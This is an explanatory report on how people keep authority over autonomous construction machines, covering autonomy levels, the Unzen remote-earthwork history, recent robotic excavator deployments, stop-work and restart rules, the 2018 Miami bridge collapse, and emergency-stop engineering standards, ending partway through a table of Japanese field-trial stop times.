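# Human authority over autonomous robots in remote construction: stop-work rights, phase gates and intervention latency

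## What is remote autonomous construction, and where do people remain in charge?

Remote autonomous construction is building or earthmoving work in which machines dig, haul, level or compact using their own sensors and programs, with no operator on board and the people responsible for them at a distance. Those people may be in a control cabin a few hundred metres from the pit or in another part of the country, and plans for building on the Moon would put them much farther away. Machines that work this way are called autonomous construction robots. A remote supervisor is a person who watches one or more of them from off site and may start, stop or redirect them.

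Autonomous construction robots are typically ordinary excavators, dump trucks, bulldozers and rollers with added sensors, a computer and a radio link. Contractors want them because some ground, such as the slopes below an active volcano, is too dangerous for a driver, and because skilled operators are scarce and many are close to retirement.

When a machine's cab is empty, people still choose the job, start and stop the machine, and judge whether the finished work is good enough to build on. Their distance from the site changes what they can see and how soon they can act.

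### One excavator at four levels of control

The same excavator can work at every level of autonomy, from manual control to digging alone. *Artificial intelligence-based vehicular automation fitted to excavators to automate trenching*, a 2023 case study by the European Union's workplace-safety agency (EU-OSHA), describes one such machine, a standard excavator fitted with an American start-up's trenching kit. The kit, which usually takes two to three hours to fit, adds cameras, satellite positioning, motion sensors and a computer that can steer the machine. An operator can disable the computer from the cab or remotely.

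With the computer off, an operator sits in the excavator's cab, works the levers and keeps a lookout. If someone walks behind the machine, the operator has to notice and stop.

The second level is teleoperation, in which a person directly controls a machine's movements from a distance. The operator drives the same excavator from outside the cab, through a remote interface. The operator still decides every movement of the bucket, but now relies on cameras and sensors for information about the trench, and each command has to travel to the machine.

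In supervisory control, a person sets goals, watches and intervenes while the machine handles its own movements. For the trencher, a trained operator enters where the trench should run, draws a geofence (a digital boundary that confines the machine to a working area), sets up emergency stops around the site and starts the excavator. The software then steers and digs. The operator watches from the cab or on a screen and can take over by remote control at any time. *Development of CPS Platform for Autonomous Construction* (Kasahara, Akinari and colleagues, 2024) describes the division of labour in one such system, a Japanese research platform for a dump truck and a backhoe. A person clicks a button to choose a stored task. The program fetches the task from a database, checks the state of the machine and sends commands at the right moments. It plans the truck's path and speeds, and calculates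 how each of the backhoe's joints should move over time.

At full autonomy, the machine finishes the job without anyone having to watch throughout. In the trencher's autonomous mode, camera-based software recognises a pedestrian in less than a second and pauses the machine until it is safe to resume. The agency says the operator may supervise closely or "disengage as needed", but also concludes that human operators stay in control at all times. These claims are hard to reconcile, since a person who has disengaged keeps the right to intervene but may lack the attention to use it. The evidence is also weak, because it comes from interviews at the company that sells the kit, which reported no incidents, and not from tests of the machine.

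Companies use "fully autonomous" more loosely than engineers do. *自動施工の取組について*, a March 2026 briefing on automated construction by Japan's Ministry of Land, Infrastructure, Transport and Tourism (MLIT), defines a scale of automation. Level 0 is remote control, level 1 is on-screen guidance for the driver, level 2 is partial automation of one machine, and level 2.9 is complete automation of one machine. At level 3, several machines work together but people assign the tasks. At level 4, the system assigns them, and level 5 removes all remaining restrictions. An excavator that digs with an empty cab after a site manager has set the plan would arguably be level 2.9.

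Both schemes describe who moves the machine and who assigns its tasks, but they don't settle who holds authority. A contractor could give a bystander a stop button, or withhold one, at any level. The same machine can also operate at different levels. HeavyQuip Magazine's *Develon, Gravis and Holcim Join Forces for Autonomous Excavation* (2025) reported that an excavator with Real-X, a system sold by the South Korean manufacturer Develon, can run autonomously, by remote control or from the joysticks. People near such a machine need to know which mode it is in, because the mode determines whether anyone is looking out for them.

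### From the Unzen volcano to empty cabs

Remote construction began as a response to danger. *Current Status of Unmanned Construction Technology Developed using a Test Field System* (Ihara and Tamura, 2020) traces it to 1969, when a contractor used a remote-controlled amphibious bulldozer on the Joganji River in Toyama Prefecture. At that time, operators watched the machine directly and stayed within about 50 metres of it.

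The next step was a response to Mount Unzen, a volcano on the island of Kyushu that erupted in November 1990 after 198 quiet years. Pyroclastic flows (avalanches of hot gas and rock) and mudslides repeatedly struck the land below, and debris filled the basins built to catch it. Crews had to empty the basins, but people could not safely enter the area, so in 1993 the government invited companies to propose unmanned machines for the job. The machines had to be controllable from at least 100 metres away, break up rocks two to three metres across, and withstand brief periods at 100 °C and 100% humidity.

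Ohmori and Mano (1995), engineers at the contractor Fujita, describe one of the trials, run by their company, in *The Tele-Earthwork System Best Adaptable to Remote-Operated Construction Equipment*. Operators in a control room between 100 and 1,800 metres away drove breakers, hydraulic shovels, bulldozers and dump trucks by watching monitors, with vehicles on site relaying the signals. In March 1994 they removed 6,500 cubic metres of rock in twenty days, or 325 a day. In July they removed 16,000 cubic metres at about 1,000 a day, with larger equipment and more practice. Ohmori and Mano call the results almost equivalent to manned work, yet they put the efficiency at 40 to 80%, depending on conditions. The lower half of that range is a large loss of efficiency, justified mainly where crews cannot be sent in.

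Regular unmanned work at Unzen started later that year. Ihara and Tamura date it to August 1994, while Itoyama, Nishijima and Hirazawa (糸山, 西島 and 平澤, 2018), of the ministry's Unzen office, date the first debris removal in the closed zone to October in *雲仙・普賢岳における無人化施工技術*. They also report that cameras and monitors let operators work from up to about 300 metres away over a direct radio link and 2,000 metres through a relay. From 1995 satellite positioning guided the machines accurately enough to build concrete dams, and from 2009 wireless networks let crews run many more machines at once without radio interference. In fiscal 2011 the office tried controlling machines over about 80 kilometres of optical fibre.

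In all of this a person still drove each machine. Remote driving is still used on dangerous ground. In November 2026, The Construction Index's *Kobelco tests remote excavation system in Ukraine* (2026) reported a trial of the Japanese manufacturer Kobelco's teleoperation system on a debris-clearance site near Kyiv. The aim was to let operators drive from a safe area and to speed up reconstruction, according to Construction BTP's *À Kiev, une pelle Kobelco travaille sans opérateur à bord* (2026).

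### How much unmanned work there is now

Japan's infrastructure ministry, MLIT, publishes a count of the projects it commissions that use autonomous or teleoperated machines. *国土交通省の遠隔・自動施工の取組について*, a ministry briefing with figures compiled in May 2026, reports that 9 projects used autonomous machines in fiscal 2025, up from 4 the year before, and 41 used teleoperated ones, up from 21. Nineteen of the 41 were erosion-control works of the kind that began at Unzen. The earlier autonomous projects were at dams and one erosion-control site. They now include river, road and coastal works, and regional contractors as well as large firms carry them out.

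These are counts of projects, including those where robots do little of the work. On a beach-replenishment job at Komatsu, on the Sea of Japan coast, one operator loaded a dump truck with a teleoperated backhoe and then commanded the truck to leave. The truck drove itself to the tipping point and unloaded. According to the ministry's March briefing, the two machines handled about 1,580 of about 16,000 cubic metres, a tenth of the total, and took about one and a half times as long as conventional work. On a road embankment in western Japan, a self-driving roller compacted 150 metres of a 1,100-metre job.

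The ministry found no serious accidents in its trials over the two years, but thirteen projects are too few to establish much. Even if each project had a one-in-five chance of a serious accident, there would be about a one-in-twenty chance of seeing none across all thirteen.

The largest claims come from the United States. Bedrock Robotics, a San Francisco company founded in 2024 by former engineers of the robotaxi firm Waymo, fits excavators with cameras, laser scanners and software that learned from field work. Robotics and Automation News (2025) reported in November that Bedrock's excavators, then at a supervised stage, had loaded over 65,000 cubic yards (about 50,000 cubic metres) of earth into human-driven trucks at the site of a future factory. According to ENR's *Bedrock Robotics Moves Earth With Autonomous Excavators*, the contractor, Sundt Construction, planned to move about 700,000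 cubic yards in all, and its project manager estimated that Bedrock's machines made up about 10% of utilisation on the site.

In August 2026, after a year of testing under human supervision, Bedrock removed the operators from its excavators' cabs. *Bedrock Robotics' first operator-free excavator deployments take off* (Oitzman, 2026) lists three projects in Texas and Nevada, including a water treatment plant and a site with 1.2 million cubic yards of material to move. The machines include the Caterpillar 336 and 352, both large production excavators, according to *Bedrock Puts Fully Autonomous Cat Excavators To Work*.

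The excavator halts if a person or an object comes too close, pauses when it detects a fault and runs only in approved conditions, the company's chief executive told Construction Dive. Building Design+Construction's *Fully automated excavators deployed on construction jobsites* reported that it works alongside other equipment without barriers and, after stopping for a person, stays still until the area is clear. This safety case differs from the Japanese one, where the ministry's current rules assume an area with no people in it.

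There is much less information about the people involved. A site manager sets the initial plan. Bedrock's technology chief told Oitzman that the machine will "call home if it gets stuck" and that there is a process for handling the call. The company also speaks of a "person in the loop". The kit has a mobile-network link that allows remote monitoring, according to the Association for Advancing Automation's *Bedrock Robotics*. The launch reports by Oitzman, Construction Dive and Building Design+Construction don't specify who takes the call, where that person sits, how many machines they look after, or whether they or a worker on the ground can stop a machine that has not called home. The last gap matters most because a human stop exists largely for problems the software doesn't detect, which wouldn't trigger a call. The reports also don't specify who approves the conditions for work or whether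 a person has to agree before digging resumes.

In Switzerland, the construction group KIBAG is using a 22-tonne Develon excavator in a former quarry at Tuggen. The excavator uses Real-X, a system Develon developed with the Zurich company Gravis Robotics. The Asia Business Daily's *Unmanned Excavator Deployed for the First Time* reported the deployment in April 2026. The site manager has assigned the machine a trench to dig that is 300 metres long, six wide and three deep. According to Hub-4's *Develon reaches new milestone in Autonomous Earthmoving*, the use of such machines in public spaces is not yet clearly regulated, but KIBAG may run one on its own land under a "technical supervisor".

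Hub-4 refers to a technical supervisor, a role the Bedrock reports do not name. It does not report whether the supervisor stands beside the trench or watches a screen, whether they must watch all the time, or what controls they have. A Develon manager mentions an "E-Stop" among the company's other safety products without linking it to this machine. Equipment World's *Watch Develon’s New 27-Ton Excavator Run Autonomously With Gravis Robotics Kit* described a screen for a similar Develon excavator at a trade show, with columns showing how far the ground is from the target surface. This display helps an operator judge progress, but spotting a person in the wrong place requires a different view.

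Of these accounts, only EU-OSHA's states plainly that people can stop the machine from the cab, remotely, and with buttons around the site.

### Three powers on three timescales

People have three kinds of authority over the robots, each on a different timescale. They can stop a machine's motion, which takes seconds. They can stop work until someone has looked into a problem, which lasts from minutes to days. They can also approve the next phase of the project, a decision they prepare over days or months. Distance weakens each of these powers in a different way.

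Distance delays a supervisor's command to stop a moving machine. Suppose a dump truck moves at 1.5 metres per second, a brisk walking pace, and a remote supervisor needs two seconds to receive the picture, notice a person and get a command back to the truck. The truck travels three metres before its brakes begin to act. The supervisor also needs a working link and has to be looking at the right screen. A remote supervisor can therefore back up stops on site but is a poor substitute for them, which is why both Bedrock and the trencher's maker put the fastest stop in the machine itself, and why the trencher's operators also place stop buttons around the site.

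A delay of a few seconds hardly matters to someone who wants to halt work for the afternoon, but they need a reason to stop, and hazards are harder to notice off site. Stop-work authority is the recognised right, and often duty, of a person to halt work they believe unsafe without needing permission. It developed among people who could see hazards directly, such as a trench wall cracking. EU-OSHA's case study gives a small example of the awareness lost off site, noting that a skilled operator can feel the resistance of a buried water pipe through the machine and avoid breaking it. At Unzen, crews had to use equipment to regain such awareness. Ihara and Tamura describe how the unstable lava dome was watched by eye and by camera, with image processing to see through the fog and an earthquake detector in the operation room.

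Distance can also remove a reason to stop work, because the operator is no longer exposed to the weather. The Komatsu beach gets winter gales and waves that break over the works, but the operator there sat in a heated indoor cockpit. One stated aim of the trial was to revise the criteria for suspending work. That is sensible for the operator's safety, but bad-weather rules written for a driver may also have protected the machine, the quality of the work and anyone else on the beach. A contractor who relaxes the rules has to check each of those separately.

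Of the powers people keep, approving the next phase is the one least affected by signal delay. Bedrock points out that concrete, steel, mechanical and electrical work all wait until the earthwork is complete, so a large site already has natural places for a phase gate, a point that the robot may not pass without a recorded human approval. A lag of seconds or even minutes hardly matters to a decision that takes a week. Evidence is harder to get, because the person who signs cannot walk over the fill or take a sample. Unzen's engineers faced this problem early because inspectors could not enter the closed zone. They introduced satellite positioning to control the laying of concrete in 1995 and its compaction in 1999, and later worked on remote versions of surveying instruments, load tests and core drills. Some evidence must be collected before the machine moves on. KIBAG's trench at Tuggen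 will hold rock to keep the foot of a hill from slipping, and once the rock is in, nobody can inspect the trench floor without digging the rock out again.

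## Who has the right to stop the work, and what changes when nobody is on site?

An excavator operator who thinks a trench wall is about to collapse can climb down from the cab and walk away. This gets the operator out of danger and also stops the machine, because nobody else is driving it. The law treats these two effects separately. A worker's right to refuse dangerous work protects that worker, while a right to stop everyone's work, which only some rules grant, also protects other people. Employers and inspectors can order a halt too. These differences are rarely noticeable with an ordinary excavator, but an autonomous construction robot keeps digging no matter who walks away.

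### Refusing, stopping and ordering a halt

In 1988 the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, adopted Convention 167 on construction safety, which 34 states had ratified by April 2024. Article 12, reprinted in the ILO's *Inspecting Occupational Safety and Health in the Construction Industry* (2009), requires national law to let workers remove themselves from a danger that they have "good reason to believe" is imminent and serious. They must tell their supervisor at once.

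American versions of the right to refuse set more conditions. An internal safety order at NIST, the US standards institute, cites the federal regulation 29 CFR 1977.12(b). Staff must reasonably believe that the task would expose them to death or serious injury, must refuse in good faith, and must already have asked a manager, without success, to remove the danger. At Department of Energy sites, 10 CFR 851.20 lets workers decline a task that they reasonably believe poses an imminent risk of death or serious harm to them, if normal reporting would take too long. A refusal under these rules doesn't oblige any colleague to stop. This can be easy to miss because NIST describes refusal as the right of staff to "stop their own work".

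A separate paragraph of the Energy Department's rule lets workers stop other people's work when they discover employees in imminently dangerous conditions or facing other serious hazards, so the person who calls the stop need not be the one in danger. Workers must act "in a justifiable and responsible manner" and follow the site's approved procedures. Another clause, on the procedures contractors must set up, covers only cases where workers believe there is no time for normal reporting, and a cautious employer could use it to read the right narrowly. SLAC, a physics laboratory in California, reads the right broadly, and its procedure makes stopping work in imminent danger both a right and a responsibility of every worker in its facilities.

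The US rules for offshore oil and gas go further. Companies must grant all personnel the authority and the responsibility to stop work "without fear of reprisal" (30 CFR 250.1930, eCFR). This applies to any condition or practice that could reasonably be expected to cause death, serious physical harm or significant environmental harm. Anyone who receives the order must comply immediately, and the person in charge of the job must make sure the work stops in an orderly way.

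The most direct stop-work rule applies to cranes. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011), at 29 CFR 1926.1417(y), requires a crane operator to obey a stop signal "irrespective of who gives it". Anyone who becomes aware of a safety problem must alert the operator or the signal person by signalling a stop, according to the text at FindLaw, a legal reference site. Normally only one person at a time may direct a crane, because conflicting signals are dangerous, but anyone may signal a stop. A further section, FindLaw's *Authority to stop operation*, lets an operator with a safety concern stop and refuse loads "until a qualified person has determined that safety has been assured".

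Canada's federal *Canada Occupational Health and Safety Regulations* (Justice Canada, 2006) required operators of motorised materials-handling equipment to obey an emergency stop signal from anyone the employer had granted access to the workplace. They did not require operators to obey a trespasser, who can stop a crane under the American rule by waving both arms.

Employers have a duty, as well as a power, to stop dangerous work. Article 12 of the ILO convention requires an employer to "take immediate steps to stop the operation" when workers are in imminent danger, and to evacuate them as appropriate. In Japan, MLIT's safety guideline for civil engineering works, a technical document without the status of a statute, arguably applies earlier, when a contractor foresees an accident. The contractor must then suspend work at once, get people out and take safety measures. The March 2026 edition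 extends the evacuation from the contractor's workers to everyone working at the spot, whether or not they are employees.

An inspector can order work to stop based on documents alone, even if nobody has seen a hazard that day. According to the eCFR, the US offshore regulator may shut down all or part of an exploratory drilling operation in the Arctic if the company's plan for correcting faults found in a safety audit, or its progress on that plan, is unsatisfactory. Such an order is too slow to protect a person standing behind a machine, but it can address problems that nobody on the rig has the standing to raise.

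### Do workers use the right?

Weber, MacGregor and colleagues (2018), in *We can stop work, but then nothing gets done*, ran ten focus groups with workers in the liquefied petroleum gas industry. They found that stopping work depends on procedures, colleagues and technical circumstances as well as an individual's willingness, and that written authority to stop work needs a workplace that supports it. Focus groups can reveal reasons like these, but not how often people stop work.

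*Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* (Havinga, Bancroft and Rae, 2021), which shares an author with Weber's study, reports three months of observation at a water utility. The lead researcher rode with six repair crews, ten operators in all. Stopping was ordinary, and more than half of the days included a stop of some kind. Operators who worked alone handed over at least part of almost half the jobs the researcher saw. A crew would call the scheduling desk and explain what the job needed, and the desk would send somebody else, with nobody asking the crew to justify itself.

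The figure of almost half includes every job that a crew left, or considered leaving, unfinished at the assigned time, so it is not a rate of safety stops. The reasons included the end of a shift and a reluctance to cut off customers' water around dinner time. The operators didn't regard these as safety decisions. That may be why they found them easy, since handing a job over was a way of getting it done properly. They were more inclined to carry on when no other crew was free or when leaving meant an open hole in a street.

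Written rules rarely stopped work. All but one of the crews said that a checklist they had completed that day contained at least one item they considered impossible. They worked anyway, because the next crew would face the same item. The researcher saw a checklist requirement stop a job only once, when an operator realised that the site was inside a rail corridor and needed a railway observer. Stopping was useful in that case because the observer would make the work safer.

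Other evidence is thinner. Safety+Health's *Stop-work authority* quotes a manager at an American drilling and remediation firm who said it averages about 30 stop-work incidents a year, a figure that is hard to judge without knowing the firm's size. The firm rewards good use of the authority with "Cascade Coins" and a company-wide email. Safety+Health also mentions a survey in which many employees feared retaliation if they stopped a job. An article from the American Society of Safety Professionals says some workers don't know they have the authority, and that ambiguous risks and social pressure discourage others from using it.

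Companies often respond with assertiveness training and signed pledges, but Havinga and colleagues doubt that these do much. They note that some aviation courses made trainees more willing to challenge a superior in exercises, but research has not found that this kind of training improves safety overall. A pledge can also give an employer grounds to blame a worker who signed it and did not stop. They recommend giving crews another way to finish the job that the crews can arrange themselves. Their evidence comes from one utility with a helpful scheduling desk, but the advice carries over well to robots. A remote supervisor gives up much less by stopping an excavator if they can switch it to teleoperation, or send it to a second trench while someone examines the first.

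### The Florida bridge that nobody closed

In March 2018, five organisations knew that cracks were growing in a new footbridge over a busy Miami road. Each had some power to stop the work or get the road closed, but none used it. *Pedestrian Bridge Collapse Over SW 8th Street* (2019), by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructs how that happened. Florida International University owned the bridge, MCM was building it, FIGG had designed it, and the firm Bolton, Perez inspected the work for the university. The Florida Department of Transportation controlled the road.

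People did stop work on this project when they had a clear reason. On 24 February, workers removing temporary supports heard a loud crack, paused and inspected the concrete. On 10 March, as transporters set the 53-metre span on its piers, it twisted more than the permitted half a degree. Someone called "all stop", and the moving contractor halted immediately and corrected the twist in about ten minutes.

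Later that day, as planned, a crew released the tension in steel rods inside two of the bridge's diagonal members, and cracks at the foot of one member grew. MCM emailed photographs to FIGG on the afternoon of 12 March and called some of the cracks rather large and of concern. FIGG replied the next morning that it did not see a safety issue, and repeated this twice that day. It recommended tightening the rods in the cracked member again. The cracks were over 16 millimetres wide, more than 40 times the 0.4 millimetres that engineers often accept in reinforced concrete.

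MCM passed the job to a specialist contractor, Structural Technologies, as a "rushed request". The specialist came closer to refusing than anyone else, answering that the design engineer needed to analyse the bridge before anyone did more work on it. MCM wrote back that FIGG had already confirmed there was no safety concern, and the specialist accepted this second-hand assurance and drew up the paperwork the same day.

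On the morning of 15 March, FIGG's engineer went up to look at the cracks and then presented the re-tightening plan to all the parties. According to the inspectors' minutes, the engineer said the cracks looked "more significant in person than on the photographs". Bolton, Perez learned of the plan only at that meeting, too late to get its specialist inspector to the site. At about 1:46 that afternoon, just after the crew finished tightening the rods, the span fell onto cars waiting at a red light. Five people in the vehicles and one worker died, and ten others were injured.

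Several parties had authority over closing the road or suspending the work. The state could close the road whenever it judged it necessary. Florida's engineering rules gave FIGG's engineer the authority to direct a closure to protect the public. The university could appoint assistants with power to suspend the work. Bolton, Perez had, on paper, the same authority as the state's own project staff, but had to exercise it together with the state and the university. MCM and FIGG had applied for lane closures earlier in the project and knew the procedure. The NTSB concluded that neither the university nor any of the three firms took responsibility for declaring the cracks unacceptable.

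The investigators blamed the collapse on design errors, inadequate review and poor engineering judgement. A halt would have emptied the road, though it would not have made the bridge sound. ISHN's *Multiple errors, inadequate peer review led to pedestrian bridge collapse in Florida* reports the board's view that all five organisations made the outcome worse by failing to stop work and close the street. A separate investigation by OSHA, the federal workplace-safety agency, also found that the engineers in charge should have closed the street, according to the Miami radio station WLRN.

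The span's twist during the move on 10 March had a numerical limit, and the contractor moving it could halt the work. Limits existed for cracks too, but the other parties relied on the designer to judge what the cracks meant, even though the designer's own work was in doubt. Dividing the authority among five organisations probably also made it easier for each to wait for another to act. The NTSB recommended removing this discretion. When structural cracks first appear during construction, the responsible party would have to close the bridge and the road beneath it immediately, and keep traffic away until supports for the full weight were in place and inspected. This would set the condition for reopening before anyone was under pressure to reopen.

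### When the cab is empty

The American crane rule works because an operator in the cab can see someone waving. If the cab is empty, the signal has an effect only if software recognises it or a remote supervisor happens to be looking at the right screen. Before applying the rule to a robot, a contractor would have to decide who counts as the operator and how a stranger's signal would reach that person.

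The Code of Federal Regulations' *Conveyors* (2010) requires an employer whose operator works from a remote point to provide a means of stopping the motor at the motor as well. The Code of Federal Regulations (2021) keeps the same wording. Someone beside the belt can therefore stop it without first reaching the operator. An excavator is harder to equip because it moves, and a person would have to approach it to press a button on its side. Portable buttons, or buttons around the edge of the site like those the trencher's operators set up, would suit it better.

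The supervisor, by contrast, has a stop control but may not see the danger. The mountain tunnel chapter of MLIT's guideline contains a useful test for this. A designated person must constantly watch the rock face for cracks, water and loosening, and get everyone away if a rockfall threatens. A contractor may use digital technology for the watching only if it is at least as safe as direct observation by eye. The engineer's remark in Miami suggests that photographs can fail such a test even when an expert examines them. The crane rules cover a complete loss of the view or the link. According to FindLaw, if the operator and the signal person can no longer communicate, the operator must stop until they can. The equivalent for a remote supervisor would be a robot that stops digging when the picture fails.

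A remote supervisor also falls outside the right to refuse. Article 12 and the Energy Department's rule on declining a task both concern danger to the worker who refuses, and a supervisor in a control room 200 kilometres away faces none. A supervisor who won't send a robot back to work under an unstable slope can rely only on a right to stop work on behalf of others. The Energy Department's version of that right covers hazards to employees, so it may not protect a hiker who has wandered onto the site. The offshore definition suits an empty site better because it includes serious harm to anyone and harm to land or water. It would cover a robot about to rupture a fuel tank with nobody nearby, but not damage to the structure alone, such as a faulty pipe that the robot is about to bury. A contractor would have to cover that in the contract or with hold points, where work waits for an inspection.

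A driver who feels the ground give way has a personal reason to stop before any rule requires it, which a robot lacks. Engineers can program a robot to halt on a steep slope, after a fault or when someone comes near. Such a halt has an advantage over a worker's judgement, because a worker may hesitate for fear of annoying the boss. But it covers only hazards that somebody foresaw, and the company that wants the work done sets the thresholds and can change them. A programmed halt is therefore closer to an employer's order, given in advance, than to a worker's refusal.

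Article 8 of the ILO convention is its closest provision to remote management. It applies when several employers work on one site at the same time. A principal contractor who is not present must nominate a competent person or body at the site with the "authority and means" to ensure that everyone follows the safety measures. A foreman who has the right to stop a robot but no stop button has the authority without the means. For a site with a few people and several robots, the article suggests that a local person should hold a stop control. It offers less guidance for a site with nobody there, where the contractor has to send someone or give the remote supervisor the view and control that a foreman would have.

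### Anyone may stop, named people may restart

One option is to let anyone stop a robot but allow only named people to restart work, after they have completed certain checks. Offshore rules already work this way. Any worker can stop the job, but it resumes only when the individual with "ultimate work authority" decides that the danger has passed or never existed, and that decision must be put in writing as soon as practicable, according to the eCFR. The crane rules are similar. When an operator stops to raise a safety problem with the signal person, both must agree that it is resolved before work continues. A crane with a "do not operate" sign stays off until an authorised person removes the sign or the operator has verified a set list of conditions, under the Code of Federal Regulations (2012).

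This asymmetry makes sense because a needless stop costs far less than an accident. Suppose a needless stop costs $2,000 in idle machines and wages, and the accident it might prevent would cost $10 million. Stopping is then worthwhile whenever the chance of the accident is above one in 5,000, so a bystander can be justified in pressing the button even if nearly every such stop proves needless. Now suppose that after the stop there is still a one-in-a-hundred chance of the accident. Restarting has an expected cost of $100,000, so it is worth spending considerable time and money to find out more first. This calculation holds only if the machine is safe once it has stopped. A raised load or a half-dug trench filling with water may still be dangerous, which is why the offshore rule requires an orderly stop.

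Nuisance stops are the obvious objection. A robot working beside a public path might halt for every worried passer-by. Ten stops a day, each taking a distant supervisor 20 minutes to clear, would use up a third of a ten-hour shift. Clearing stops faster is a better remedy than following the Canadian text and accepting stops only from people with permission to be there, because on an unmanned site the person in front of the machine may well not have permission. At two minutes each, ten stops would take 20 minutes a day. But a two-minute check can turn into a reflex, and a contractor who finds that supervisors clear every stop within seconds should assume they are no longer checking. The water utility's experience is mildly encouraging, since it coped with very frequent stops by planning for them.

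Sabotage is harder to dismiss, because the best model for the proposal comes from offshore platforms, where strangers are rare and "all personnel" means people who arrived by boat or helicopter. On land, a protester or a disgruntled neighbour could hold up a project for days by pressing buttons. Even so, a stop is the least dangerous command a stranger could give, and a camera can record anyone who presses a physical button. Stop commands sent over a network are riskier, because one false message could halt every machine on several sites. It would be reasonable to let anyone use the buttons but require proof of identity for the network command. Even with both measures, a badly timed stop could do damage, for instance on a beach with the tide coming in.

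Commercial pressure mainly affects the decision to restart. If one person makes that decision, managers know whom to pressure, and that person may simply be wrong. In Miami, five organisations in effect left the decision to a single firm, which had a reputation to protect and faced a contractor in a hurry. A better choice is someone who is not answerable for the schedule or the work in question. Requiring a second person to agree, as the crane rule does, makes pressure harder to apply, and a written reason gives investigators a record to examine. These safeguards take time, especially if the independent person is asleep in another time zone. The contractor can lose less time by having other approved work ready for the robot, which is also the lesson from the water utility. If the robot has nothing else to do, pressure to restart will grow by the hour, and the arrangement will depend on whether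 the named person can resist it.

The offshore rule cannot apply unchanged to an empty site, because it requires the person who permits the restart to be "on the facility", presumably so that they can go and look. A remote version would have to require fresh evidence from the place where the problem arose, and a visit if the cameras can't supply it. It would also have to rule out some automatic restarts. When software has stopped an excavator because it detected a person, letting the machine resume once the same software finds the area clear may be acceptable. But when a human has ordered the stop, the software may never have detected the problem, and in that case a clear camera view is no evidence that the problem has gone.

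People on site also need to know whom to call. Under 30 CFR 250.1931, everyone on an offshore facility must know who holds the ultimate authority at all times, including when it passes to someone else. When several facilities work together, one person must hold it for the whole operation. For robots that a control room watches in shifts, this would mean recording a handover at each change of shift and keeping a current name and telephone number at the site gate. If one company's robot is loading another company's trucks, the two companies would also have to agree before work starts which of them can restart the job.

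## What happens in the machine when someone orders a stop?

A stop button usually acts on an unmanned machine indirectly. In a wireless system, pressing it changes the signal from a transmitter, a receiver on the machine detects the change, a controller cuts power to the moving parts, and brakes hold the machine where it comes to rest. An emergency stop is a machine function, triggered by a person, that halts hazardous motion as fast as is safe. The stop is complete only when the machine reaches a safe state, a condition it can hold without causing harm, even without power or communication.

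### From the button to the brakes

At the Naruse Dam quarry in northern Japan, the contractor Taisei has run a self-driving 55-tonne-class dump truck. Taisei engineer Aoki (2023) reports in *自動化建機を安全に運行させるためのシステム開発状況* that the person watching from a remote control room keeps an emergency-stop transmitter within reach. Conventional wireless stops send a signal only when someone presses the button, so a flat battery or a hill in the way can leave the truck running. Taisei's transmitter continuously sends a signal that lets the truck run, and the truck stops when the signal ends. This is a form of heartbeat, a regular signal whose absence for a set time makes the machine stop by itself.

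According to Aoki, the truck makes an emergency stop if someone presses the button, the transmitter's battery runs out or the radio link fails, and it won't start driving automatically if the stop switch is already broken. Without that last check, a broken switch could go unnoticed until somebody needed it.

On the machine, the receiver feeds a safety controller, a simple computer or set of relays that only allows or cuts off the machine's power. On an excavator, the controller typically closes a valve in the low-pressure oil supply that moves the main hydraulic valves. Commands from the driving software then have no effect, even with the engine running, which engineers call a hydraulic lock. On a truck, the controller may shut down the engine and release the oil pressure that holds the parking brake off, so springs apply the brake.

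The last step is to confirm that the machine has stopped. A brake command on a screen is poor evidence, because the brake may have failed. A speed sensor reading zero and a pressure sensor on the brake are better evidence. Anyone about to walk up to the machine also needs a signal they can see. In the Japanese field trials, lamps on the machines gave this signal, but teams used the colours differently. According to MLIT, a blue lamp meant automatic operation on one team's dump truck and bulldozer, but on another team's mower it meant that a person was driving.

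### Three kinds of stop and how reliable they must be

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, divides stops into three categories by what happens to the power. Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?* gives the definitions. In category 0, the machine's actuators (the motors and other parts that move it) lose power immediately. In category 1, they keep power until they have brought the machine to rest, then lose it. In category 2, they still have power after bringing the machine to rest.

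On the Naruse truck, a category 0 stop would cut the engine at full speed and leave the brakes to stop the truck. The engine usually drives the steering pumps on large trucks, so the truck might be hard to keep on the road. A category 1 stop would brake the truck in a straight line, then shut off the engine and set the parking brake. A category 2 stop would leave the truck standing with the engine running. These categories apply only approximately, because the standard concerns electrical equipment and the truck is largely diesel and hydraulic.

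Category 2 is unsuitable for emergencies because a fault in a machine that still has power can set it moving again. The sensor manufacturer wenglor's *Stop Category* reserves category 2 for changes of operating mode and permits category 0 or 1 in a dangerous situation. Control Design's *How machines stop in emergency situations* assigns emergency stops to category 1. That suits a moving truck but not every machine, because cutting power immediately may be better when an arm is crushing someone. The drive manufacturer Kollmorgen bases the choice on a risk assessment of the particular machine. Even when power is cut immediately, a machine may coast, so Schneider Electric's *Definitions* warns people to stay out of the working zone until it stops.

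A second standard, ISO 13850, covers the emergency stop as a whole. According to Kollmorgen, one person must be able to trigger the stop by hand, it must always be available, and its use must be obvious without instructions. It also takes priority over other functions. The button is red on a yellow background where practicable, and the design must guard against accidental presses, according to iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery*, which summarizes the standard's 2006 edition, since replaced. Resetting the button may permit a restart but must not cause one.

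ISO 13849 covers how reliable such a function has to be. A greater hazard requires a more reliable protective measure, as a manual by the motor manufacturer JVL explains. The standard grades safety functions from level a to level e by their probability of dangerous failure per hour. For an emergency stop, a dangerous failure is one that would leave the button without effect. A designer chooses the level by considering how serious an injury could be, how often people are exposed and whether they could get out of the way. The truck could kill someone and would be hard to dodge, but people seldom enter its area, so its emergency stop needs level d, which permits less than one dangerous failure per million hours.

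At that limit, a truck working 4,000 hours a year would have a 0.4% chance each year of losing its emergency stop, and a fleet of 50 would lose one about every five years. No one has to be hurt if a technician finds the fault before anyone needs the button. The level applies to the whole chain, so the failure rates of its parts add up. If the radio equipment contributes 0.3 dangerous failures per million hours and the valves and brakes contribute 0.8, each meets the limit alone, but their total of 1.1 exceeds it.

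### Field trials of wireless stops in Japan

MLIT has summarised 17 field trials of automated and remote-controlled machines by contractors and manufacturers. Most of the trials included an emergency stop, and the table gives the published response times for six of them.

| Team and machine | Radio for the stop | What stops | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taisei, automated machine | Digital simple radio | Engine | Within 1 second |
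| ARAV, excavator | 429 and 920 MHz | Hydraulics | 0.15 seconds |
| Kobelco and Hazama Ando, two machines | Separate from the controls | Hydraulics | Stopping begins within 1 second |
| IDEC, excavator | Bluetooth | Engine | Signal sent within 0.1 seconds, machine moves less than 50 cm |
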